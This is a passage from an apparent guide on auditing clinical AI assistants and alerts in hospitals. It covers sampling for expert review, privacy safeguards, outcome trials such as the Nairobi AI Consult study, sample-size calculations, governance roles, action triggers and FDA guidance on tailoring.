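The Brussels deployment shows that a hospital learns little from optional feedback. The assistant had a rating button, a list of reasons and a comment box. During the one-month pilot, 28 senior doctors rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. In five months of routine use, 1,028 users left 190 ratings, on fewer than 1% of answers. Griot and colleagues suggest that the rate was higher in the pilot because the volunteers were unusually keen and knew that researchers were watching.

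The ratings were also hard to interpret. In the pilot, one doctor gave an answer a thumbs-up but commented that it had failed to reproduce the surgical details in a letter. The only reported "hallucination" was a statement that the team was considering palliative care, which was true but not yet in the record. Omission was the most common reason for a negative rating, but three of the six ratings that gave this reason had no comment on what was missing.

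Clinicians can't report omissions they don't notice. Suppose 400 of 20,000 answers (2%) leave out something important. If clinicians notice a quarter of these omissions and report one in 50 of those they notice, the hospital receives two reports. If a new setting doubles the omissions and halves the share that clinicians notice, the hospital still receives two reports. A steady number of complaints is therefore no evidence that a setting is safe, although each complaint deserves investigation.

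Griot and colleagues recommend sampling conversations systematically, or having a second model flag answers that may be unsafe. The second model may share the first one's faults, so the hospital still needs experts to review some of the unflagged answers.

### Choosing cases for expert review

Experts can't read everything, so it is better to sample more heavily where the tailored and silent outputs disagree, then correct for the oversampling in the calculation. A purely random sample would consist mostly of cases where tailoring made no difference.

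Suppose the invented hospital has 12,000 consultations a quarter. A program finds that the two outputs differ in a diagnosis, next step or required item in 1,200 of them. Experts review 200 of these and 200 of the other 10,800, so each reviewed case represents 6 consultations in the first group and 54 in the second. If experts find a wrong final decision in 30 of the first 200 cases and 2 of the second 200, the estimated total is 30 × 6 + 2 × 54 = 288, or 2.4% of consultations. Dividing the 32 errors by the 400 reviews would give 8%, more than three times that estimate.

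The second sample can't be much smaller. Two errors in 200 are compatible with about 13 to 385 errors among the 10,800 consultations, and this uncertainty affects the total far more than the first group does. These are also the cases that reveal faults shared by both versions, such as a tendency, learned in training, to agree with users.

Reviewers should first decide the right answer from the record as it stood at the time, without seeing either output or the clinician's decision. Otherwise the tool may sway them as well. As in the test before release, each case would have two reviewers, with a third for disagreements. At ten minutes per review, 400 cases a quarter would take about 130 hours.

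### Privacy and the fear of surveillance

A log of first judgements records clinicians' mistakes, including those they corrected before any patient was harmed. If managers could use it in appraisals, clinicians would have good reason to protect themselves by writing something vague, copying the tool's answer into the box for their own, or moving to a personal chatbot account. The audit would then measure this self-protection instead of the tool's effect on decisions. No study has measured how often this happens with clinical AI, so the safeguards here are based on reasoning about clinicians' incentives.

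The hospital should report results by setting, specialty and level of experience, and only for groups of, say, ten clinicians or more. This loses little information, because figures for individuals are mostly noise. Two doctors who would each order a test for 70% of their patients in the long run can easily differ by 15 points if each treats only 20 patients. Comparing groups with 400 patients each reduces the margin of error on the difference from 28 points to about 6.

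The log can use codes instead of names, and somebody outside the clinicians' line of management can hold the key. The hospital should write down in advance when that person may use the key, for example when a reviewer finds a patient in immediate danger. Clinicians could see their own results privately. The nine doctors whose standing instructions named a favoured drug are too few for a group report, but each of them could learn how her recommendations differed from the silent ones. The hospital can promise staff how it will use the log, but it should tell them before they take part that it cannot promise a court will never ask for it.

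Patient privacy also limits the audit. To protect anonymity, the Brussels researchers sorted conversations by the user's first message and an automatically generated title, without reading the assistant's answers. They found that 36.8% of conversations were searches for specific information and 11.0% sought support for a clinical decision, but they could not tell whether any answer had left out a warning. Reviewers in a decision audit have to read the answers and the patient's record, so they need the same duty of confidentiality as the clinicians who treat the patient. The hospital can reduce the privacy risk by keeping the log on its own computers, removing names before review, and deleting the full text once the case is scored and any dispute about the score is resolved.

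## Audit the effect on patients' health

A decision audit can show that a setting leads clinicians to miss diagnoses, but not how many patients this harms, because whether a patient recovers or dies doesn't depend only on the diagnosis. An outcome audit, a recurring check of how the tool changes patients' health, measures the harm directly but needs far more patients. The studies of real care below compare a tool with no tool, or one version of an alert with another. None compares patients' health under tighter and looser limits on tailoring, so the case for applying their methods to tailoring rests on reasoning, not direct evidence.

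### Better notes, but no clear change in health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients there without a doctor. AI Consult runs GPT-4o inside the record system. It checks what the officer types and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it detects a problem.

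The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Interviewers phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and Kenyan family doctors then judged whether treatment had failed. Neither the interviewers nor the doctors knew which group a patient was in. Failure meant the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or more specialised care, or suffered an adverse event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

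The doctors also graded 2,000 visit notes. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and those of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

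WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although there were 102 failures with the tool and 94 without it. The raw and adjusted results probably differ because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the group without it, while another had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics whoever provides it, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which supports the adjusted figure.

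Better notes did not lead to a clear improvement in health, possibly because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes without changing the treatment. Officers also disregarded much of the advice. Of 1,000 red alerts that the doctors reviewed, 91.8% were mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed only 19.5% in full. The doctors considered the officers' responses unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

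Some of the advice was also harmful. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a review of 1,469 records from the same network in 2024, found harmful recommendations in 115, of which 67 reached the final notes. In 118 records, the tool's advice led the clinician to remove a risk that was in the original notes. These counts do not account for how serious each harm was, but they show how bad advice can offset part of the benefit.

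Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) had earlier studied 39,849 visits in the same network. Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but patients did not report significantly different outcomes.

### Comparing tighter and looser limits

To isolate the effect of tailoring, the audit must give both groups the same tool and vary only the limits on it. For example, the invented hospital could let half of its 600 assistant users save an instruction to be brief, but not the other half. The comparison should include every eligible patient these clinicians treat, even if nobody opened the assistant. Limits can affect health by changing how often clinicians use the tool, and an analysis of only the cases where they used it would miss this.

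**Randomising clinicians or units** is the most direct design. Its main bias is contamination. Clinicians under different limits discuss cases and cover for one another, which makes the groups more alike. In the Kenyan trial, a configuration error also briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool. Randomising whole units reduces contamination but leaves fewer units to compare, and these may differ from the start.

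NYU Langone Health in New York has had to deal with such differences in its routine randomised tests of alerts. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of three messages urging doctors to help patients stop smoking. Doctors acted on 27% of alerts that mentioned extra revenue, 25% of those that mentioned hospital policy and 21% of those that mentioned quality of care. But before the test, the same three groups of practices had acted on 26%, 21% and 21% of identical alerts. After adjustment for differences between practices, the wording had no significant effect.

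Each round of this test took four or five weeks, and the team chose safety measures before it began. *Learning health systems in primary care* reports that NYU Langone evaluated ten existing practices by randomised trial in one year. Most hospitals would have to be selective about what they test. *Building to learn* describes a trial unit at another health system that received 51 applications, selected eight and had carried out five of those trials by early 2023. Rapid tests work well for measuring how clinicians respond to an alert, but a few weeks is rarely long enough to measure effects on patients' health.

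*Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* (Trinkley, Kroehl and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial at UCHealth, a Colorado health system, that came closer to isolating the effect of tailoring. The trial randomised 28 clinics to one of two alerts that recommended a beta-blocker for certain patients with heart failure. One alert followed the vendor's standard design, and the other took account of what local clinicians and patients wanted. Clinicians changed the prescription after 14% of the locally tailored alerts and none of the vendor's.

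Clinicians also "adopted" 62% of the local alerts and 29% of the vendor's, but adoption meant doing anything other than dismissing the alert outright, and only the vendor's alert had a dismiss button. The alerts also differed in which patients triggered them and what information they displayed. The trial counted only 87 patients across the two alerts, and its statistical tests ignored the grouping of patients by clinic, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The trial is evidence that local design can change prescribing, but it was too small to show an effect on health.

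Researchers can also randomise whether a system adapts to the individual user. *Examining Care Planning Efficiency and Clinical Decision Support Adoption* (Yao, Dunn Lopez and colleagues, 2023) reports an online simulation that did this. In it, 203 nurses planned care using a system that could match its displays to their skill at reading graphs. The researchers measured planning time and acceptance of recommendations, but not effects on health, because the simulation had no real patients.

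**Staggered introduction** suits a hospital that has already decided to change its limits. All units start under the old limits and switch to the new ones in random order. The main bias comes from other changes over time, because most of the data under the new limits come from later months.

SCREEN, a trial of sepsis alerts at five Saudi hospitals, used this design. According to *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, the alert was to run hidden on 45 wards, then become visible in nine groups of five wards, one group at a time. Critical Care Reviews reports that 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days with visible alerts and 3.1% with hidden ones, but after adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts.

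The pandemic began during the trial, and 11.8% of patients in the visible group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the hidden group. This imbalance made adjustment necessary, but the whole apparent benefit depends on the statistical model. The problem could be worse in a single hospital. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* planned a staggered introduction in six units of one US hospital, where an unusual month on one ward could sway the result.

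**An interrupted time series** compares outcomes after a change with those expected from the earlier trend. It needs no randomisation, so a hospital can use records it already has. The main source of bias is that something else may have changed at the same time.

Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025), in *Digital innovation in healthcare*, used this design to study sepsis screening at three NHS trusts, English organisations that each run several hospitals. Before adjustment, the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after screening began. After adjustment for trends and patient mix, only one trust had a clear reduction, of 17%. At a fourth trust, which introduced electronic records but no sepsis tool, the odds of death rose by 27%. A hospital that changed its record system and its limits on tailoring in the same month might blame the limits for such a rise. The researchers also followed patients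 with upper gut bleeding, whom sepsis screening should not affect, to detect this kind of problem.

**A comparison around a threshold** estimates an alert's effect by comparing patients who score just high enough to trigger it with very similar patients who score just below that. At Stanford Hospital, a score of 65 out of 100 triggered an alert telling the patient's nurse and doctor to meet. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, estimated that for patients at the threshold, the alert reduced the combined rate of emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). They found no clear change in deaths.

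Part of the reduction may have occurred because nurses had less reason to call the emergency team once the alert had brought a doctor to the bedside, even if the patient was no healthier. The main bias in this design arises when treatment changes the score used to sort patients. Gallo and colleagues used each patient's highest score, which early treatment might have lowered, though they saw no sign of this.

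The result also applies only to patients near the threshold, and 963 of 9,938 had scores within seven points of it. A hospital could use the design to judge a small change. If wards have a 6% sepsis threshold and the alarm makes little difference to patients whose risk is about 6%, raising the threshold to 6.5% would probably do little harm. The comparison would not show whether raising it to 10% would be safe. It also can't be used to test a template or memory, because these have no threshold.

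Randomising clinicians is usually best for the assistant's settings because each clinician has her own account. Staggered introduction suits ward alarms better, as long as enough wards take part.

### Which outcomes to measure, and for how long

The outcomes to measure depend on how the setting might cause harm. If the setting raises the sepsis threshold, the hospital could measure delays in antibiotics, transfers to intensive care and deaths. If it instructs the AI to be brief, the hospital could measure return visits and diagnoses that other doctors make later.

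The audit should also measure harms from more treatment. In SCREEN, after adjustment, the odds of a new *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a gut infection that antibiotics can cause, were 30% higher with visible alerts, and the odds of starting dialysis or similar treatment were 20% higher. A hospital that counted only timely antibiotics and deaths would have missed both increases. These two results may have the same weakness as the mortality result, since they come from the same disrupted trial.

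Combining several outcomes into one measure provides more events but can hide changes in the most serious ones. The Kenyan trial's definition of treatment failure counts a second visit for the same cough and a death as one event each. Six patients died in the trial and 27 were admitted to hospital, so a modest fall in return visits would outweigh a doubling of deaths in the combined count. The hospital should report each outcome separately.

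Deaths in hospital are easy to count, but a setting that led to earlier discharge could reduce them without reducing total deaths, because more patients would die at home. SCREEN, for example, counted patients who went home before day 90 as alive. National death records would solve this if the hospital can link to them. Whether an outcome is good also depends on what the patient wanted. Avoiding a transfer to intensive care is not a success for a patient who wanted every treatment, and a death in hospital is not necessarily a failure for one who chose comfort care.

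Some harm appears only after the study ends. WEMU describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Nairobi clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold until AI Consult flagged his high heart rate. She listened to his heart and heard a sign of a defect, which a specialist confirmed. She said she would otherwise have sent him home. If she had, and his cold had cleared up and nobody had found the defect within 14 days, the trial would have recorded no treatment failure.

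This single case doesn't show how often the tool helps, but it does show why an audit needs a longer follow-up to detect a missed cancer or heart defect. The hospital could check for new cancers a year after a patient's visit and compare how advanced they are under each set of limits. It may have changed the limits twice by then, so the analysis must use those in force at the original visit, which the decision log records. Agweyu and colleagues also raise the possibility that long reliance on such a tool erodes clinicians' skills. This could harm even patients for whom nobody used the tool, and it would be almost impossible to detect in a two-week study.

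### How many patients an audit needs

To compare the share of patients who have an outcome in two equal groups, the number of patients needed in each is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares in the two groups. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated from the unrounded values, for a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. If mortality falls from 15% to 14%, the term in square brackets is 0.2479 and the difference squared is 0.0001, so each group needs about 19,500 patients.

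Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional one provides less new information. The formula assumes that outcomes are independent, so the hospital must multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Here *m* is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ, the intra-class correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians. For 50 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so the required number of patients nearly doubles.

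| Change to detect | Patients per group, if independent | Patients per group, allowing for clinicians | Clinicians per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely antibiotics, 60% to 65% | 1,470 | 2,910 | 59 |
| Readmission, 15% to 13% | 4,720 | 9,350 | 187 |
| Treatment failure, 2% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 21,400 | 428 |
| Deaths among very sick patients, 15% to 14% | 19,500 | 38,500 | 771 |
| Deaths among all ward patients, 3.1% to 2.9% | 114,000 | 226,000 | about 4,500 |

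The invented hospital can put only 300 clinicians in each group. Waiting for more patients helps only up to a point, because 300 clinicians can never provide as much information as 300 / 0.02 = 15,000 independent patients. The hospital would therefore never reach the 19,500 it needs for deaths among very sick patients. Before giving up, it should estimate the correlation from its own records, since 0.02 may be too high. The planning figures for the Kenyan trial imply a correlation of about 0.006, which would raise the maximum to more than 50,000. Having each clinician work under both limits at different times would also help, because her results under one could be compared with her own results under the other.

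Even then, one hospital may have too few patients to study deaths. *Implementing an evidence-based computerized decision support system to improve patient care* describes an Italian hospital with 489 beds and more than 15,000 admissions a year. If 3,000 of those patients have a serious infection and 15% of them die, then, allowing for differences between clinicians, a study of whether patients get antibiotics on time would take about two years. A study of deaths would take about 26 years, or two years at 13 such hospitals.

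The Kenyan researchers faced the same problem. They planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but the adjusted estimate was only five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The formula gives almost exactly that number for a fall from 2% to 1.75% when it includes the trial's own allowance for grouping.

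Tailoring is likely to have an even smaller effect than the tool itself. In the decision audit's worked example, tailoring led to 31 fewer correct diagnoses per 1,000 consultations. If mortality without tailoring were 3%, and one in 20 of the patients who missed out on a correct diagnosis died as a result, mortality would rise to 3.155%. Detecting this rise would take about 195,000 patients per group, even without allowing for patients sharing clinicians. The silent comparison of answers would take about 540 cases.

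A single hospital can therefore study frequent steps in care that have a well-established link to health, such as timely antibiotics, and perhaps common outcomes such as readmission and length of stay. Studying deaths, rare injuries and late cancers requires pooled data from many hospitals. Those hospitals must define outcomes and limits in the same way. They must also compare patients within each hospital before combining the results, because adding up the raw totals could repeat the problem with the Kenyan figures.

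A hospital should still investigate individual deaths while it waits for pooled results. Sofi reports two deaths during the earlier Kenyan study that following the AI's alerts might have prevented. Two deaths are too few for a statistical comparison, but reviewers can check whether a setting hid or changed a warning.

### Differences between groups of patients

As with user profiles, an average can hide harm to a minority. With tailoring, the patients most at risk may be those unlike the ones a clinician usually sees, such as a retired smoker whose doctor has told the assistant that most of her patients are young athletes. The audit should check for differences by age, sex, ethnicity, language and income, but these checks would not reveal this problem if another doctor on the same ward treats mostly retired smokers. The audit should also compare each clinician's typical and atypical patients,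 then combine the results across clinicians.

Honeyford and colleagues found that, at the trust with a paper screening tool, introducing the tool was associated with fewer deaths among older patients but not younger ones, although the adjusted overall result showed no clear effect. They suggest adapting alerts to patient groups. This would tailor alerts to patients' medical needs, so limits on adapting to users' preferences should not prevent it.

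Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that the Kenyan tool's effect varied by age, but this is weak evidence that the effect is similar across ages, because the trial recorded only 196 treatment failures and only 136 of the patients analysed were over 55. Detecting a difference in effect between two equal halves of the patients takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall effect of the same size. If one of the two groups makes up only 10% of patients, it takes about 11 times as many. For a difference of five percentage points in the effect on timely antibiotics, that means about 5,900 or 16,300 patients per trial arm, before allowing for differences between clinicians. Most questions about whether effects differ between groups therefore need pooled data.

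An audit can miss the patients who matter most if their records are incomplete. Ethnicity was unknown for about a sixth of the patients in the NHS study. The hospital should choose a few patient groups in advance, because testing 20 unaffected groups at the 5% significance level will on average produce one "significant" result by chance.

### How treatment distorts the tool's measured accuracy

Hospitals also use data from outcome audits to calculate a risk alert's accuracy, but the results become misleading once staff act on the alert. Suppose two wards each have 100 alerts, and without treatment 40 of the patients on each ward would deteriorate. Staff on the first ward prevent 10 of those cases, and staff on the second prevent 30. The alerts now appear to be right for 30% of patients on the first ward and 10% on the second, although they were equally accurate. The second ward's lead sees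 90 apparent false alarms and may ask for a higher alert threshold, which would remove warnings that her staff use to prevent deterioration.

If the vendor retrains the model on these records, it may learn that patients like those on the second ward are at low risk. It would then stop warning about them, even though they did well only because staff responded to the warnings.

The opposite error is a self-fulfilling prediction, in which acting on a prediction makes it come true. Suppose a tool predicts that 100 patients will die, but with full treatment only 60 would. Doctors believe the prediction and withdraw life support from 50 of the patients, whose chances of survival were the same as the others'. All 50 die, as do 30 of the 50 who receive full treatment. The 20 additional deaths raise the tool's measured accuracy from 60% to 80%, so high accuracy in routine use does not prove that a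 tool is safe.

A tool can also change which diagnoses appear in the records. Honeyford and colleagues explain that digital sepsis tools often record sepsis automatically from clinicians' responses, so the number of recorded cases can rise even if patients are no sicker. If the additional cases are mild, the share of sepsis patients who die will fall without anybody living longer. Early treatment can lower the count by curing an infection before it damages organs and meets the definition of sepsis. The researchers therefore studied all patients with codes for bacterial infections that can cause sepsis, a group less sensitive to such changes.

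Tailoring also distorts audits that rely on the medical record, because a tool will appear more accurate the more it copies its user. If an assistant writes a doctor's favourite diagnosis in the draft note and she signs it, the audit will count the assistant as correct.

The cleanest way to measure a risk alert's accuracy is to run it hidden from staff before they start using it, as SCREEN did on wards still waiting to introduce it. Hiding an established alert is harder to justify, because staff may have stopped looking for the signs themselves. Measuring accuracy only in patients for whom staff ignored the alert can mislead, since staff may have ignored it because those patients looked well. Once the alert is in use, the hospital should report its apparent accuracy alongside how often staff acted on it, and should not change a threshold because of apparent accuracy alone.

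## Assign responsibility and act on the findings

When an audit finds that a setting leads clinicians to miss diagnoses, someone needs the authority to change it that day, but in many hospitals it is unclear who has it. Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025), in *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine*, interviewed 22 people who use, build or oversee AI in US and UK radiology. Nearly all thought the clinician who uses a tool is ultimately responsible for the patient's outcome, but they disagreed about who should monitor the tool's performance. Some named the department, others a hospital committee, the NHS or an independent body. One radiation oncologist said hospitals put so much work into approving a tool that monitoring it becomes an afterthought.

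This leaves clinicians exposed to blame for things they didn't know about or couldn't control, a position Ganesh and colleagues call a "moral crumple zone." A nurse is in that position if a unit lead has raised the alert threshold without telling her.

### Who decides, who audits and who can switch a feature off

The division of roles below is based on argument and on practices that people described in those interviews, not on a trial.

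| Who | Decides | Can switch off without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Governance committee | Which features are free, bounded or fixed, the permitted ranges, and the triggers for action | Any feature or tool |
| Clinical safety lead, with a deputy on call | Whether a finding has met a trigger | Any setting, until the committee votes to restore it |
| Auditor | Which cases to review and what to publish inside the hospital | Nothing |
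| Department lead | Settings within the permitted range | Her own department's settings |
| Vendor | How to fix a fault in the model | A faulty feature, if it tells the hospital at once |
| Clinician | Her free settings and, always, the patient's care | Her own settings |

The auditor should not report to anyone who chose the settings under review, because a department head who spent months agreeing on a template has a reason to want it to succeed. The safety lead should be a practising clinician, because switching off a feature at night can disrupt care and she needs to understand the ward affected. At one UK hospital in the interviews, patients sit on the governance panel and also have their own panel. Patients in these roles could help the committee check that limits on user preferences do not affect patients' recorded wishes.

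Committees in the interviews differed in how much power they had. One US radiation oncologist said the local committee usually asks for better justification instead of rejecting a tool, partly because clinicians who are refused too often may bypass the committee. Other committees require every tool to pass several thresholds before use. For tailoring, a hospital can combine the two approaches by having the committee advise on bounded features, where local knowledge matters, and make the final decision on fixed ones.

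It also has to settle in advance how disagreements will be handled. A UK radiologist described a case in which AI flagged a brain haemorrhage and a radiologist saw none. The treating physician insisted on a further opinion, so a specialist at another centre had to be called in the middle of the night. With tailored tools, two doctors could have a similar disagreement because their settings gave them different answers about the same patient. A simple rule is that both should check the untailored version before asking anyone else for an opinion.

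### Fix the triggers in advance

The committee should agree on its responses before it sees any results, because a popular setting is easy to excuse afterwards. The numbers in this scheme for the invented hospital are untested starting points.

| Finding | Response | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tailored answer lacks a warning that could prevent a death | Show the clinician the warning, return all users of the setting to the untailored version, and look for other affected patients | Safety lead | Same day |
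| A setting may have contributed to harm or a near miss | Report an incident, preserve the log, and tell the patient and the vendor | Safety lead | Same day |
| A saved preference names a favoured drug or diagnosis | Remove it and talk to its owner | Safety lead | One week |
| The tailored version omits required items more often than the untailored one, by over 1 percentage point | Tighten the range, for example by raising the minimum length | Department lead | Two weeks |
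| Tailored answers are significantly less accurate than silent, untailored ones | Return to the untailored version and repeat the check | Safety lead | One week |
| Staff act for fewer patients with sepsis after a threshold change | Restore the old threshold | Safety lead | One week |
| Both versions make the same serious error | Return to an earlier model version, or switch off the tool if there is none | Committee | One week, sooner if patients are in danger |
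| Many staff move to personal chatbot accounts | Review whether a limit is too tight | Committee | Next meeting |

When tailoring causes harm, the usual response is to remove it and keep the tool. In the decision audit's invented example, removing the tailoring would add 31 correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients, while switching off the whole tool would lose 45.

Some triggers will go off by chance. If the hospital checks 20 harmless settings every quarter, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, one will look harmful about every six months. Waiting for a second bad quarter would remove nearly all these false alarms, but it would also keep any harmful setting in use for longer. If all 12,000 of the hospital's quarterly consultations used the setting in the example, another quarter would mean about 370 more missed diagnoses.

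It is therefore better to act on the first signal and check again quickly. The software can show clinicians the untailored answers while it generates the tailored ones in the background, so the hospital can keep comparing them without exposing patients to the suspect setting. The hospital would collect the 540 cases it needs in less than a week, though having two experts review each case would take about 180 hours in total. If the second check finds no harm, users will have lost the convenience of tailored answers for a few weeks.

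### What the US device guidance says about tailoring

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless it meets four criteria that Congress set in 2016. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. The agency explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated January 29, which replaced a version issued on January 6.

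Software that reads medical images is always a device under these criteria. A sepsis alert that calls for immediate action probably is too, because FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis for urgent advice. A chat assistant may not be a device if clinicians can check its reasoning and sources.

FDA's guidance lists order sets "tailored for a particular condition, disease, or clinician preference" among its examples of software that is not a device, as long as the software meets all four criteria. The guidance sets no limit on clinician preferences in that example, and its detailed examples are order sets that follow clinical guidelines. An assistant that learns which diagnoses a doctor likes is different from these order sets. A separate example, a treatment planner for cognitive impairment, takes patient preferences into account.

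Other passages could count against a tailored tool. FDA recommends that software show relevant facts about the patient, including missing data, and base its advice on inputs that "do not omit material information". A saved preference that hides a contrary test result would make the advice harder for the doctor to review, so a hospital could argue that it undermines the fourth criterion, though FDA does not discuss this case.

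The 2026 text is also more lenient than the 2022 one about software that makes a single recommendation. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An assistant that drops four diagnoses because its user rarely considers them would not qualify for this exception on that ground. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, notes that FDA supports its concern about automation bias only with a 2004 aeronautics article. That is a fair criticism of the citation, but experiments with radiologists and other clinicians have since provided stronger evidence.

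For tools that are devices, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers changes after approval. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing future changes to its AI, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that changes outside the plan, or changes that fail its tests, still need one.

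A plan can include local changes. In the December 2024 version of the guidance, FDA cited the characteristics of a clinical site or of individual patients as examples of reasons for such changes, and asked manufacturers to specify which local conditions justify them. It also suggested that manufacturers set boundaries for automatic updates, similar to a permitted range. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* reports that the August 2025 version still covers changes specific to a site or patient, as long as the device keeps its intended use.

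User preference is not among those examples, and it would be hard to justify a change on that basis alone. The FDA said that planned changes should aim to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. Lowering the sepsis threshold for a ward with sicker patients might meet that standard, but raising it because staff dislike alarms would not, unless the manufacturer could show that fewer alarms led to better responses. A hospital that adjusts a threshold itself should ask the vendor in writing whether the new value falls within the device's authorised use.

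Both documents are non-binding guidance for industry and FDA staff, so neither obliges a hospital to limit tailoring or audit it.

### Other rules the committee has to check

Under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a hospital that uses a high-risk AI system must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. A hospital that substantially modifies such a system takes on the provider's legal duties. European hospitals should therefore check whether a planned change to the system's settings could count as a substantial modification, and when each duty takes effect.

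In England, the NHS has clinical safety standards for makers of health software and for the organisations that deploy it. These standards rely on a clinical safety officer and a hazard log, and the log is a natural place to record the risks of each bounded setting. US hospitals should check the Joint Commission's guidance on AI, written with the Coalition for Health AI, and the federal transparency rules for decision support in record systems. The committee's lawyer should confirm which version of each standard, guidance document or rule is in force and whether it treats a change in user settings as a change to the tool.

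### How responsibility affects doctors' judgement

A randomised experiment with written cases suggests that a hospital could not avoid much of this work by telling doctors that they are fully responsible for any decision they make with AI. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) analysed the answers of 96 licensed physicians, 24 in each of four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten cases from a Chinese licensing exam, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. Physicians who disagreed with the model's diagnosis could revise their answer.

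One group read that physicians bore full responsibility, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally. A third, "dynamic" group saw prompts about accountability when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group received no statement about responsibility.

| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
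| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The dynamic group's advantage over the control group was 12.5 percentage points (confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Full responsibility made no significant difference to either measure. Accuracy was lower with equal responsibility, which could be due to chance, but that group's confidence was significantly further from its accuracy than the control group's was.

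Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses at similar rates, but their accuracy differed by 22 points. An audit that counted only how often doctors accept advice would not have shown the difference between the best arrangement and the worst. Measuring satisfaction would not have shown it either, because both groups found the task less demanding and the collaboration more effective than the control group did.

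The result needs replication before a hospital relies on it, because the groups were small and the physicians knew which arrangement they were in. The confidence measure is also hard to interpret. Liu and Wu define it as the difference between confidence and correctness. If they calculated it case by case, a score of 0.040 would mean that physicians in the dynamic group averaged at most about 14% confidence in their wrong answers, which is implausible. They may instead have compared each physician's average confidence with her overall accuracy. Liu and Wu did not measure whether physicians felt responsible. They also warn that physicians may start to ignore the prompts over time.

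Tailoring could also weaken a safeguard of this kind, because a tool that copies its user disagrees with her less often and so triggers fewer prompts. In the decision audit's example, tailoring roughly halved the share of cases in which they initially disagreed. A hospital that tries such prompts should trigger them when the clinician disagrees with the silent, untailored output.

### Who answers for a muted warning

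In the earlier sepsis example, somebody dismissed an alarm at noon, when the patient's risk was 11%, and it was still muted at six, when the risk had reached 40%. If the patient dies, at least four parties could face questions: the person who dismissed the alarm, the nurse on duty at six, whoever set the mute to last twelve hours, and the vendor.

For *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ulizio, Dua and colleagues held focus groups with 19 clinicians, developers, administrators and patient advocates at the Texas Medical Center. The participants disagreed on whether the clinician should take full responsibility for errors that result from AI.

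A court would apply its own country's law to the facts, so no general rule can predict the outcome. The hospital's own policy can reasonably assign responsibility according to what each person knew and controlled. The person who dismissed the alarm is responsible for her judgement when the risk was 11%, but not for a rise in risk that the software hid from her. The nurse at six is responsible for what she could see at the bedside and on the screen. Whoever set the muting period is responsible for letting the muting continue after the risk had nearly quadrupled. The vendor is responsible for explaining clearly what muting does.

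Ulizio and colleagues also describe a new Texas law, Senate Bill 1188, which requires clinicians to disclose any use of AI for diagnosis and to review AI-generated records closely. Reviewing a record does little for the patient if the record doesn't include the warning, which is another reason to keep the risk estimate visible even when the alarm is silent.

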